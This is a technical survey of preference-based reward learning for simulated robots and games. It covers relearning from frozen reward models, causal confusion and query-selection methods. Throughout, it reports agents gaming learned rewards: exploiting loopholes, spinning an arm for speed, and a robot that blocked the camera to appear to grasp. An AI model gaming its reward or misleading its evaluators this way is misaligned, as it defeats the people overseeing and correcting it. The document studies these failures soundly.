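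Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. Every run used the same number of comparisons, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of clips. In an example run of eight million timesteps, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, whereas in a run of one million they were spread more evenly from bad to good. An agent that becomes competent early then produces mostly good clips and few that show the transition from bad to good behaviour. The reward model overfits to good behaviour and guides an agent that is just starting poorly.

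To see how large this effect might be, we can suppose that the original agent needs 200,000 timesteps to learn to run. If it trains for a million timesteps, a round of comparisons happens every 20,000, so ten rounds, or 400 comparisons, fall within the learning period. If it trains for eight million, a round happens every 160,000, so only two rounds, or 80 comparisons, fall within that period. The other 1,920 mostly show one competent run next to another.

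This explanation is still a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues did not test whether adding poor clips to the comparisons from a long run would rescue the new agents. They also did not find the effect in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a corner. Training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents there, although one measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards did grow. They suggest that in such a small world the original agent may either find the best policy for the current reward in every round or fail to explore at all, which would leave little room for a gradual decline.

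### Two rooms and five reward models

Another experiment shows how a reward model can mislead a new agent about places the original agent seldom visited. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents usually stayed there, so the clips often showed too little of the outer room to determine the reward model's scores there.

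McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training new agents by trial and error, so poor exploration can't explain a failure. With a single reward model, some of the new policies across 20 seeds did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged an ensemble of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have revealed its benefit.

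The failures came from squares in the outer room that had mistakenly high scores. McKinney and colleagues call these errors reward delusions. During training, people's comparisons tend to correct such overestimates, but a frozen reward model gets no more comparisons, so a new agent can settle on one of these squares permanently.

Averaging makes extreme mistakes much rarer. Suppose 200 squares have never appeared in a comparison, and a reward model's scores for them vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the best familiar square has a score of 2. The probability that at least one unfamiliar square beats it is

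$$1 - \big(1 - P(Z > 2)\big)^{200} \approx 0.99$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The average of five independent reward models has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, so a score of 2 is now about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability drops below 0.1%. Real ensembles gain less than this because their members learn from overlapping data and tend to make similar mistakes.

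### Earlier signs in Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs per game. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted to its early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained agent loses most rallies in Pong, so the early clips probably taught the reward model to penalise missing the ball but rarely included a point being won.

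Pong's reward model was trained on too little good play, whereas HalfCheetah's was trained on too little bad running. The Pong case was not relearning, because no second agent was involved. The normal schedule in the 2017 experiments guards against both gaps to some extent. The rate of queries falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the second million timesteps receive as many comparisons as the next two million. McKinney and colleagues kept the rate constant, which gives more weight to late behaviour.

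Ibarz and colleagues also slowed their queries over time in their Atari experiments, but this was not enough to make the learned rewards reusable. They froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the reward, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game scores fell.

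The original agents' behaviour would not have revealed these loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues found that, after successful training, the learned and true rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But they compared the rewards on the trained agents' play, and a new agent plays differently.

### Accurate predictions and poor policies

A reward model can also fail when it has learned from a large and varied set of clips. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 recordings, from expert to random behaviour. A synthetic labeller compared every possible pair, which makes

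$$\frac{324 \times 323}{2} = 52{,}326$$

comparisons. The researchers then trained new policies on the resulting rewards for a million timesteps, with three runs for each task.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move a robot arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
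| Itch Scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures came from the learned rewards rather than from poor training, since the learned rewards gave the bad policies higher totals than the good ones. In Reacher, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the policy trained on it and 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The first policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked an arm that only folded below one that reached the target, but high speed correlated slightly with high reward in its data. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the clips, so even a small reward for speed added up to a large total.

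Accuracy on new pairs revealed little of this, because those pairs came from the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs. In some tests, higher accuracy went with worse policies. One synthetic labeller, modelled on *B-Pref*, discarded pairs of low-scoring clips. The reward model trained on its answers was at least as accurate as one trained on perfect answers, yet it led to far worse policies. This fits McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, since the reward model was trained without comparisons between bad clips.

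HalfCheetah was an exception. Under the reward learned from the larger sets of comparisons, the policy trained on the true reward scored about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose reward depends mostly on forward speed, a direct input to the reward model. Their clips also ranged from random to expert behaviour. The contrast with McKinney and colleagues' long runs therefore suggests that coverage matters, but the evidence is weak because the two studies differed in many other ways.

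Such a range was not enough in Lunar Lander. The reward model was right about 94.3% of new pairs, but the policies trained on it averaged −747 points by the true reward, compared with 179 for policies trained on the true reward.

### Causal confusion and missing coverage

Tien and colleagues attribute many of these failures to causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people want. Unlike missing coverage, causal confusion can occur even when the comparisons include plenty of good and bad behaviour, because the feature varies with quality and the answers do not show which of the two the labeller cared about.

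Feeding involves both problems. Let $x$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The labeller wants the spoon to be close to the mouth, so part of the true reward is $-|x|$. The reward model learned something closer to $x$ itself. In front of the face, the two are identical:

$$-|x| = x \quad \text{when } x < 0$$

Comparisons between clips from in front of the mouth would fit both rewards equally well, however many were collected. Both rewards are 0 at the mouth, but 10 centimetres behind it the true reward is −0.1 and the learned one is +0.1. Most of the recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had little evidence to correct its mistake. The policy learned to push the spoon towards the head and even past it.

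An ensemble is less likely to help here than in the example of the two rooms. Averaging partly cancels out random errors in different reward models, but all the models could learn the same wrong rule from the same recordings. Having people compare a clip of the spoon behind the head with one of the spoon at the mouth would distinguish the right rule from the wrong one.

Another remedy is to remove misleading inputs. Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on Reacher by removing the arm's angles and speeds, which play no part in the true reward, from the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

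Hiding too much information from the reward model is also harmful. When the reward model for the Feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

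Itch Scratching doesn't fully fit either explanation. Scratching requires the tool to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance between touches and not press too hard. The reward model could observe everything it needed to detect a scratch, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input showing whether a scratch had just happened. The comparisons may have covered the behaviour well enough, but the network may have failed to learn a complicated rule from them.

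### Correcting mistakes during training

Ibarz and colleagues argue that the failures of frozen rewards can be corrected if people keep comparing clips while the agent trains, because they will see it exploit a loophole and mark the behaviour down. In their experiments, exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. During normal training, scores sometimes dropped while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drop was temporary. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded from Pong that people's feedback has to continue throughout training. The spoon behind the head seems well suited to this kind of correction, because anyone who saw it would object. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons repeatedly for this reason, though they explored the idea only in a preliminary way.

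The correction requires the agent to exploit the loophole often enough for people to see it. It also requires the agent to do something else often enough for people to compare the two. If a fraction $p$ of randomly drawn clips shows the exploit, the probability that at least one of $n$ queries pairs it with other behaviour is

$$1 - \big(1 - 2p(1-p)\big)^n$$

In a round of 40 queries, the probability that at least one compares a clip showing the exploit with a clip that doesn't is about 55% if 1% of clips show the exploit, and over 99.9% if 10% do. If the policy has settled on the exploit and 99.9% of clips show it, the probability falls to about 8%, because most queries then compare two clips of the exploit, as happened with the hovering spacecraft. People also have to recognise the problem in a clip that lasts only a second or two.

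Even when it works, this process corrects only the mistakes that the current agent makes. McKinney and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and the rewards still failed with new agents. People can correct each new agent's mistakes too by comparing clips of its behaviour, but the reward then depends on their continued comparisons.

Another way to avoid loopholes is to penalise the policy for straying from the behaviour that people compared. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output. Performance got even worse because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too.

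### Relearning tests since 2025

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results with hand-written rewards that a program then corrected using comparisons. New policies with different random seeds reached nearly the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had while the reward was being corrected. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the original ones, which makes the reward useful again, but only under limited optimisation.

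The method may succeed partly because each query compares the current policy with a separate reference policy, which keeps the clips from all becoming alike as the current policy improves. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a realistic one, which suggests that the reference policy's coverage mattered more than its skill. When half of the queries compared the current policy with itself, learning was less efficient and less stable, although final performance in the pandemic task was higher. These experiments do not isolate the effect of coverage on relearning, and they start with a reward that already contains useful information about the task.

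*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a related test that freezes a reward model after an initial phase of training. Policies then trained on the frozen model did as well as policies trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including Reacher and HalfCheetah. In a tomato-watering task, the policy exploited the reward model and its true performance dropped. This test is easier than relearning because the policy keeps what it learned in the initial phase instead of starting from random behaviour.

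### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because demonstrators are usually competent and seldom show how to get from bad behaviour to good. The learner's own attempts can fill this gap during training. In adversarial imitation, for example, the classifier trains on the agent's mistakes as well as the demonstrations. But once the agent behaves just like the demonstrator, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, and its final scores may be of little use to a new agent.

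Some methods have done well on this test. McKinney and colleagues cite one whose new agents matched the expert, and another that estimates the expert's range of behaviour from the demonstrations alone, so its reward doesn't depend on what an original agent did. These results come from different tasks and algorithms, so they do not show that demonstrations generally produce more reusable rewards than comparisons.

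Demonstrations can also cause causal confusion. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, studied learners that pool recordings from several experts. Each expert has personal habits, and the learner may treat a habit that is common in the recordings as part of the task. A policy trained on that reward can fail when the environment's physics changes and the habit no longer accompanies success. Their method keeps the experts' recordings separate and penalises the reward for relying on features whose connection with expert behaviour varies between experts. Policies trained on these rewards did better when the physics changed. The method needs recordings from several experts whose habits differ, since a habit they all share would still look like part of the task.

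## Getting simulated robots to produce clips worth comparing

An agent can produce varied clips itself, without a demonstrator. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) had the agent explore without a task before the comparison loop began, to avoid using the first queries on the near-identical clips of an untrained policy.

### A reward for visiting new states

While the agent explores, it trains on a reward that has nothing to do with any task. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

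$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ describes how often the agent visits state $s$. The entropy is low if a robot keeps to one posture and high if it spreads its time evenly over many.

A robot's state can consist of dozens of positions and speeds, so counting visits to each state is hopeless. The software estimates $p(s)$ from the gaps between stored states instead. Take $N$ stored states, and let $d$ be the distance from one of them to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $d$ around that state contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, and in $q$ dimensions its volume is $c\,d^q$ for some constant $c$. The density there is therefore roughly

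$$p(s) \approx \frac{k}{N c\, d^{\,q}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log p(s) \approx q \log d + \text{constant}$$

Lee and colleagues drop the constants and give the agent a reward of $\log d$ for each state. The reward is 0 when the neighbour is one unit away and −4.6 when it is 0.01 units away. A robot that keeps still visits nearly the same state repeatedly, so its reward falls until it does something else. A spacecraft trained on this reward would therefore gain little by hovering.

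The exploration phase lasts only 10,000 timesteps, or about ten episodes in the locomotion tasks. The first queries can then use clips of anything the robot did in that time.

### Relabelling old experience

The second change is in how the agent uses its past behaviour. In the 2017 loop, the policy trained only on fresh experience, because the reward kept changing and old scores went out of date. This wasted a lot of experience, so the agent learned more slowly and needed people's attention for longer.

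PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes the reward it earned at the time. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a four-legged robot lying on its back and kicking, and later answers lowered that score to −0.3. The store would still contain thousands of steps marked 0.8, and the policy would keep learning from them. Lee and colleagues therefore recalculate every stored reward each time the reward model changes. This takes no human time, and it gives task rewards to the behaviour from the exploration phase, which had none.

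The researchers tested PEBBLE with a synthetic labeller, using ten runs per setting. On three locomotion tasks (a running cheetah, a walking two-legged robot and a walking quadruped), agents with 1,400 queries performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The researchers' updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, but some of these needed far more queries, with budgets of 25,000 for opening a drawer and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a target area. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, one person would take between 42 and 69 hours to answer 50,000 queries.

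The ablation used the quadruped and 1,400 queries. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase made the robot learn faster and perform better at the end of training. Exploration also helped the updated 2017 method on the quadruped and the two-legged walker, so its value does not depend on relabelling.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied clips, but the ablation also changes the policy that enters the comparison loop, since an agent that has explored can already move its limbs in many ways. To separate the two effects, one could use the exploration clips for the first queries and then reset the policy to random weights.

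The tests with people were small, and the researchers did the training themselves. They watched one-second clips for at most an hour, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. The two-legged walker had achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg when it was trained on the benchmark's own reward. With 200 human answers, it learned to use both legs.

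### Paying the agent for uncertainty

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before anyone has expressed a preference, so it treats a new way of falling over as no less interesting than a new way of standing up. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus that lasts into the comparison loop and depends on the answers collected so far. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same answers from different random starting weights. The agent's reward at training step $t$ is

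$$r_t = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the three predictions for an action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The models tend to agree about behaviour that people have compared often and to disagree elsewhere. The bonus therefore sends the agent towards behaviour on which people's answers are scarce, and the next queries can include it. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks over time. With $\rho = 0.0001$, one of the values they tried, it halves about every 6,900 steps. This limits the risk of endless exploration, which Freire and colleagues suspected with their own bonus.

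The bonus is also small. Liang and colleagues keep every predicted reward between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions can't be much more than 1, and they multiply it by a $\beta$ that starts at 0.05. If the average prediction for a new state is 0.2 below that for a familiar one, even the largest possible disagreement won't close the gap. RUNE can favour an unfamiliar state when the predicted rewards are close, but it can't make up for reward models that badly underrate a state, which was the problem that Freire and colleagues described.

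The table shows success rates on some of the robot arm tasks, with standard deviations over five runs. All the labels were synthetic.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object into a target area | 10,000 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Sweep an object into a target area | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
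| Close a window | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |

Four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, so RUNE's advantage in two rows of the table probably comes from a single run. If one of the ten runs failed by chance, it would be among PEBBLE's five half the time. RUNE also seems to have had a failed run at unlocking a door.

The pattern across tasks is stronger evidence, since RUNE had the higher average in 12 of the 14 settings that Liang and colleagues report and tied in the other two. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, which don't use the reward models, also helped PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. Part of the gap between RUNE and plain PEBBLE may come from tuning, because Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for each bonus and reported the best, while plain PEBBLE has no decay rate to tune.

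### Choosing among the clips that exist

An agent that explores well still produces far more clips than anyone can watch, so the software has to pick some. Many systems use ensemble disagreement to do this. Each reward model in the ensemble predicts the probability that a person will prefer clip 1. Say the three predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Both pairs average 0.5, but the variance is about 0.11 for the first and zero for the second, so the software asks about the first. The models may all predict 0.5 for the second pair simply because its clips are nearly identical.

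By default, PEBBLE picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, whether or not the models disagree about them. In terms of the information measure introduced earlier, this rule is based on how uncertain the answer is, without accounting for how much of that uncertainty comes from the person.

Picking clips in these ways has helped less than one might expect. Picking by disagreement did worse than picking at random on some of the 2017 tasks, and no better in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found that both of their selection rules beat random choice on the quadruped, and generally on the harder arm tasks. The rules made little difference for the cheetah, the two-legged walker, closing a drawer or opening a window.

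A good selection rule can make rare clips much more likely to reach people, but it can only pick clips that are in the pool. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows the spacecraft landing, and people answer 40 queries in a round, each comparing two clips. If the software draws the 80 clips at random, the chance that at least one shows a landing is 8%. If it first draws 800 clips and uses a perfect rule to spot landings, the chance rises to 55% with the same number of answers. If the policy never lands the spacecraft, a clip of a landing has to come from exploration, a demonstrator, or software that constructs it by optimisation.

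### Asking about what the agent does now

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different reason for the poor record of query selection. A query can teach the reward model a great deal about behaviour that the agent no longer produces. In the paper's example, a robot is trying to grasp blocks while its overseer answers a question about not hurting people. The answer is informative, but it doesn't help the robot learn to grasp.

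They illustrated this with an agent that had to cross a flat area in a straight line, with only eight queries during training. Random choice and ensemble disagreement, both drawing on everything the agent had done so far, often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Picking only recent clips led to much better performance. Measurements on three locomotion tasks also showed that the current policy was unlikely to produce the behaviour in PEBBLE's queries.

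Their remedy, QPA (query-policy alignment), draws clips at random from the most recent episodes, usually the last ten. It takes half of the policy's training data from the same episodes, so that the policy trains on the kind of behaviour people have just compared. It also cuts each compared pair into 20 shorter pairs, each with the original pair's label.

An error bound gives the reasoning. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, $\alpha$ the error that the reinforcement learning algorithm adds when it estimates long-term value, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then the average error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

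$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies reward errors by up to 100, but it includes only errors in states the policy visits. It therefore makes sense to use the limited number of human answers on those states.

However, the bound concerns only how well the software evaluates its current policy. If a spacecraft hovers, the software could estimate the value of hovering exactly and still predict the reward for landing very inaccurately. The bound would not then indicate that a better policy exists.

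Hu and colleagues ran each method five times. With a synthetic labeller and 100 queries, QPA averaged 803 points on the two-legged walking task, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for SAC with the true reward. QPA's gains on the robot arm were small compared with the variation between runs. For opening a drawer, its success rate was 65%, compared with 58% for PEBBLE, and both had standard deviations above 40 percentage points.

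Two of the researchers also gave 100 answers themselves about clips of the running cheetah, and QPA again learned more from these answers than PEBBLE did. The cheetah trained on human answers ran more naturally than the one trained on synthetic answers, which sometimes rolled over. The benchmark's reward depends only on forward speed, so the synthetic labeller chose a cheetah sliding forward on its back over one standing still, whereas people did not.

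### Variety from the past and variety from exploration

Hu and colleagues found that performance got worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history, rather than asking only about recent clips. This is surprising if comparisons should include varied behaviour, since older clips could add variety.

Old clips add behaviour the agent has already given up. A walking robot's history contains plenty of falls, many of which people have usually compared already, but no running if the robot has never run. Drawing from the whole history therefore makes the clips more varied without adding the new behaviour a stuck agent needs. The test shows that this kind of variety can be a poor use of people's answers, but not whether clips of something new would help.

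QPA relies on its learning algorithm, SAC, to produce new behaviour. SAC rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, and performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed this reward. They also found that limiting questions to even more recent behaviour, by shrinking the pool from ten episodes to five, did not always help, possibly because two clips from such a small pool are likely to be similar.

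Hu and colleagues' explanation fits methods that store old behaviour and draw queries from it. It can't explain why choosing queries by disagreement did harm in 2017, because Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the agent's latest behaviour. Hu and colleagues note that methods that train only on fresh experience don't have the problem.

Concentrating comparisons on the current policy may also make the learned reward less useful to a new agent. McKinney and colleagues suspected that this happens when comparisons cluster around competent behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe a learned reward that guides the agent well although it differs from the true one, which is fine for someone who needs only the policy. They did not train new agents on their finished rewards, so nobody knows how well those rewards would work for one.

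A later comparison was less favourable to QPA. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six robot arm tasks, with synthetic labels and five runs each. After a million timesteps, QPA's success rate averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE's, but the two differed widely on individual tasks. QPA pressed a handle in 80% of attempts and PEBBLE in 42%, but QPA closed a window in only 26% and PEBBLE in 60%.

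### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Selection rules like these choose pairs by how an answer would affect the reward model or the policy, and they assume that the person has an answer. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied pairs so similar that people would rather skip them.

Their learner works offline: it learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never produces any of its own, so the only question is which recorded clips to compare. For most experiments they used a synthetic labeller that skips a query when the true rewards of the two clips are too close. In its milder setting, it skips when the rewards differ by less than half of the average clip's reward.

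The method learns from skips as well as answers. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers $z$, which we can think of as a position on a map, and trains on the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\big[\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\big[\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert\big]$$

One loss pushes two clips apart on a map of clips if the labeller could tell them apart, and draws them together if not. A second loss uses the labeller's answers to move winning clips towards one another and away from losing ones. The software then favours new pairs whose distance on the map is typical of pairs that got an answer. From the remaining pairs, it picks those on which the reward models disagree most.

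Reward-model disagreement alone was a poor way to find pairs the labeller could answer. On a hammer task, the labeller could answer only 13% of the queries chosen by an older disagreement-based method, compared with about half of those used by two baselines that don't select by disagreement and 63% of those chosen by CLARIFY. The order was the same on all four tasks for which Mu and colleagues report these percentages. Reward models are likely to disagree about clips of similar quality, which are hard to judge.

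The method based on disagreement got fewer answers than the two baselines but usually led to better policies, so a query that people can answer is not necessarily a useful one. Mu and colleagues found the same when they made the software pick only the pairs most likely to be clear. The success rate fell from 78% to 61% for turning a dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping. They suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar, so people kept answering the same easy question.

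In another test, real people gave 100 labels per run about the two-legged walker, in three runs per method. With CLARIFY's queries, they expressed a preference 63% of the time, and 87% of those preferences matched the true reward. With queries chosen by disagreement, the figures were 53% and 67%. The resulting policies earned an average of 421 points with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement.

Those policies were still far from good, since a policy trained on the true reward earned 830. But the test supports the synthetic labeller's rule for skipping. In a separate test on three tasks, people both expressed a preference and agreed with the true reward more often as the difference between the clips grew.

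Published query counts can leave out pairs that people watched but skipped. In the human test of QPA, people could skip any pair they found hard to judge, and the 100 answers did not include the skipped ones. If people answer 53% of queries, they have to watch about 188 pairs to give 100 answers, compared with about 158 if they answer 63%.

### Making clips easier to judge

*SENIOR* combines selection with exploration, and aims for clips that differ in ways a person can see. It first selects clips in which the robot's hand moves a lot rather than staying in one place. From the remaining pairs, it picks those in which the hand moves in a different direction in each clip. It finds the direction using principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which the hand's positions vary most. A line has no forward direction, so this method may not reliably distinguish a push from a pull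 along the same line.

The exploration bonus depends on a ratio of two densities,

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{pref}}(p)}{f_{\text{visit}}(p)}$$

where $f_{\text{pref}}(p)$ measures how densely the hand positions in the comparison data cluster around position $p$, and $f_{\text{visit}}(p)$ does the same for the agent's recent behaviour. If the densities near a door lock are 0.4 and 0.05, the ratio is 8. If they are 0.1 and 0.5 near the robot's resting position, the ratio is 0.2, so the agent gets a larger bonus for going to the lock. Ni and colleagues found that their agent soon concentrated on the area around the lock, whereas an agent trained with RUNE did not. But the bonus depends on positions that have already appeared in comparisons. If no clip has ever shown the hand near the lock, $f_{\text{pref}}$ is close to zero there and so is the bonus.

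On the six arm tasks, adding these two parts to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, compared with 60% for RUNE. The best version of *SENIOR*, which builds on a stronger learning algorithm, reached 97%. Each part helped on its own, but using both worked best. Selection helped more than exploration with the door lock but less with pressing a handle.

Ni and colleagues then moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm and tried each one 20 times. Their method opened a door in 85% of attempts and closed a box in 60%, while the best competing methods managed 55% and 35%. They used the best policy from all of each method's runs, so these figures don't show how often a run produces a good policy. All the answers came from the benchmark's reward. Ni and colleagues report no test of whether people find the selected pairs easier to compare, although that was a reason for selecting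 them.

People can misjudge a clip even when the robot visibly moves. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people comparing clips had no reason to skip these queries, because one clip appeared to show a grasp and the other didn't, and they answered with confidence.

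A filter for ambiguous pairs would not remove such a query, and more answers of the same kind would only strengthen the mistake. The exploration methods above would not correct it either, since a clip of a real grasp might look no better from that angle. OpenAI's team added lines to the scene to make depth easier for people to see, without changing the agent or the selection rule.

People's answers also depend on how the interface presents the question. A learner might assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, or the clip that is closer to the best possible behaviour. These rules can conflict, because a robot that has just dropped a cup and is reaching to pick it up may be behaving as well as possible while earning very little. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report three studies in which they showed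 participants the quantities that a given rule uses, trained them to follow the rule, or changed the wording of the question. Each intervention moved people's choices significantly closer to the rule.

Such changes could have helped with the Atari contractors, who rewarded first steps in a way the reward model could not use. The changes make answers easier for the learner to use, but people can apply the rule only to behaviour they have seen.

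Drone acrobatics is a harder test of human judgement because part of the goal is style. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), a group at the University of Zurich trained simulated drones to perform manoeuvres such as loops, then flew the policies on real drones. They also compared people's choices with those implied by an expert's hand-written reward. The two agreed on only about 61% of pairs, where coin flips would have agreed on 50%. A method tuned on answers from a synthetic labeller based on that reward could therefore score well while producing loops that people don't like.

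## Adding demonstrations and constructed behaviour to the comparisons

A rule for selecting queries can only choose among clips that exist. But if software can calculate how a machine will move, it can construct a clip of behaviour that no policy has produced. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this to learn how people want a car to drive.

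### Constructing both clips by optimisation

The method represents the reward as a weighted sum of features that a designer has chosen. In later driving tests of this kind, the features were the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars. The reward of a clip $\xi$ is

$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the clip's feature values and $\omega$ lists the weights, which are all the learner has to find. If a person prefers clip 1, then $\omega \cdot (\Phi(\xi_1) - \Phi(\xi_2))$ is probably positive. Each answer therefore cuts the space of possible weights in two and makes one side less likely. The software picks the pair of clips by volume removal, the older criterion from the first section. If people never made mistakes and every query cut the space exactly in half, ten answers would leave less than a thousandth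 of it.

An optimiser constructs the clips by adjusting the car's controls over time. A dynamics model, a function that gives the next state for any state and action, predicts where the car would go, so the clips are physically possible. Because they don't depend on what any policy has learned, even the first query could show a car merging into traffic. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward faster this way than with methods that did not actively choose queries or did not construct them.

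The method needs an accurate dynamics model, which is easy to supply for a simulated car but hard for a robot handling cloth. If the designer leaves out a feature, the learner cannot learn about it from any answer. The optimiser can also get stuck on a pair of clips that gives the learner little information. According to Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, such methods usually take a long time to find roughly the right weights, and then refine them quickly.

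### One demonstration as a head start

Palan and colleagues developed DemPref to shorten that slow start. A person first demonstrates the task, and the software uses the demonstrations to set a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to different weights before asking any questions:

$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\xi_i^D)\Big)$$

Here $\xi_i^D$ is the $i$-th demonstration and $\beta^D$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. The weights can form any vector of length up to 1. Suppose a demonstration's feature values form a vector of length 50 and $\beta^D$ is 0.02. Weights of length 1 that point in the same direction then start out $e^2$ (about seven) times as probable as weights of length 1 that point the opposite way. Three similar demonstrations raise the ratio to $e^6$ (about 400).

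DemPref's prior leaves out the sum over everything the demonstrator could have done, which the exact formula in the first section includes. That makes the prior easy to compute but sensitive to how the designer defines the features. For example, adding a constant to a feature would change the prior even though it would not change which clip anyone prefers.

Palan and colleagues tested the prior using a program with known weights, which gave the demonstrations and answered the queries. They ran each setting eight times and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

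| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration to match ten queries with one | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Faster learning, but only in the first ten queries |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Faster learning |
| Fetch: move a robot arm to a goal | 20 | Slower learning, though still faster than with none |

A single demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 queries. The set-up allowed 25 queries per run, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs or from extrapolation. The experiment measured only the weights, so it does not show whether a policy trained on them would have landed the spacecraft.

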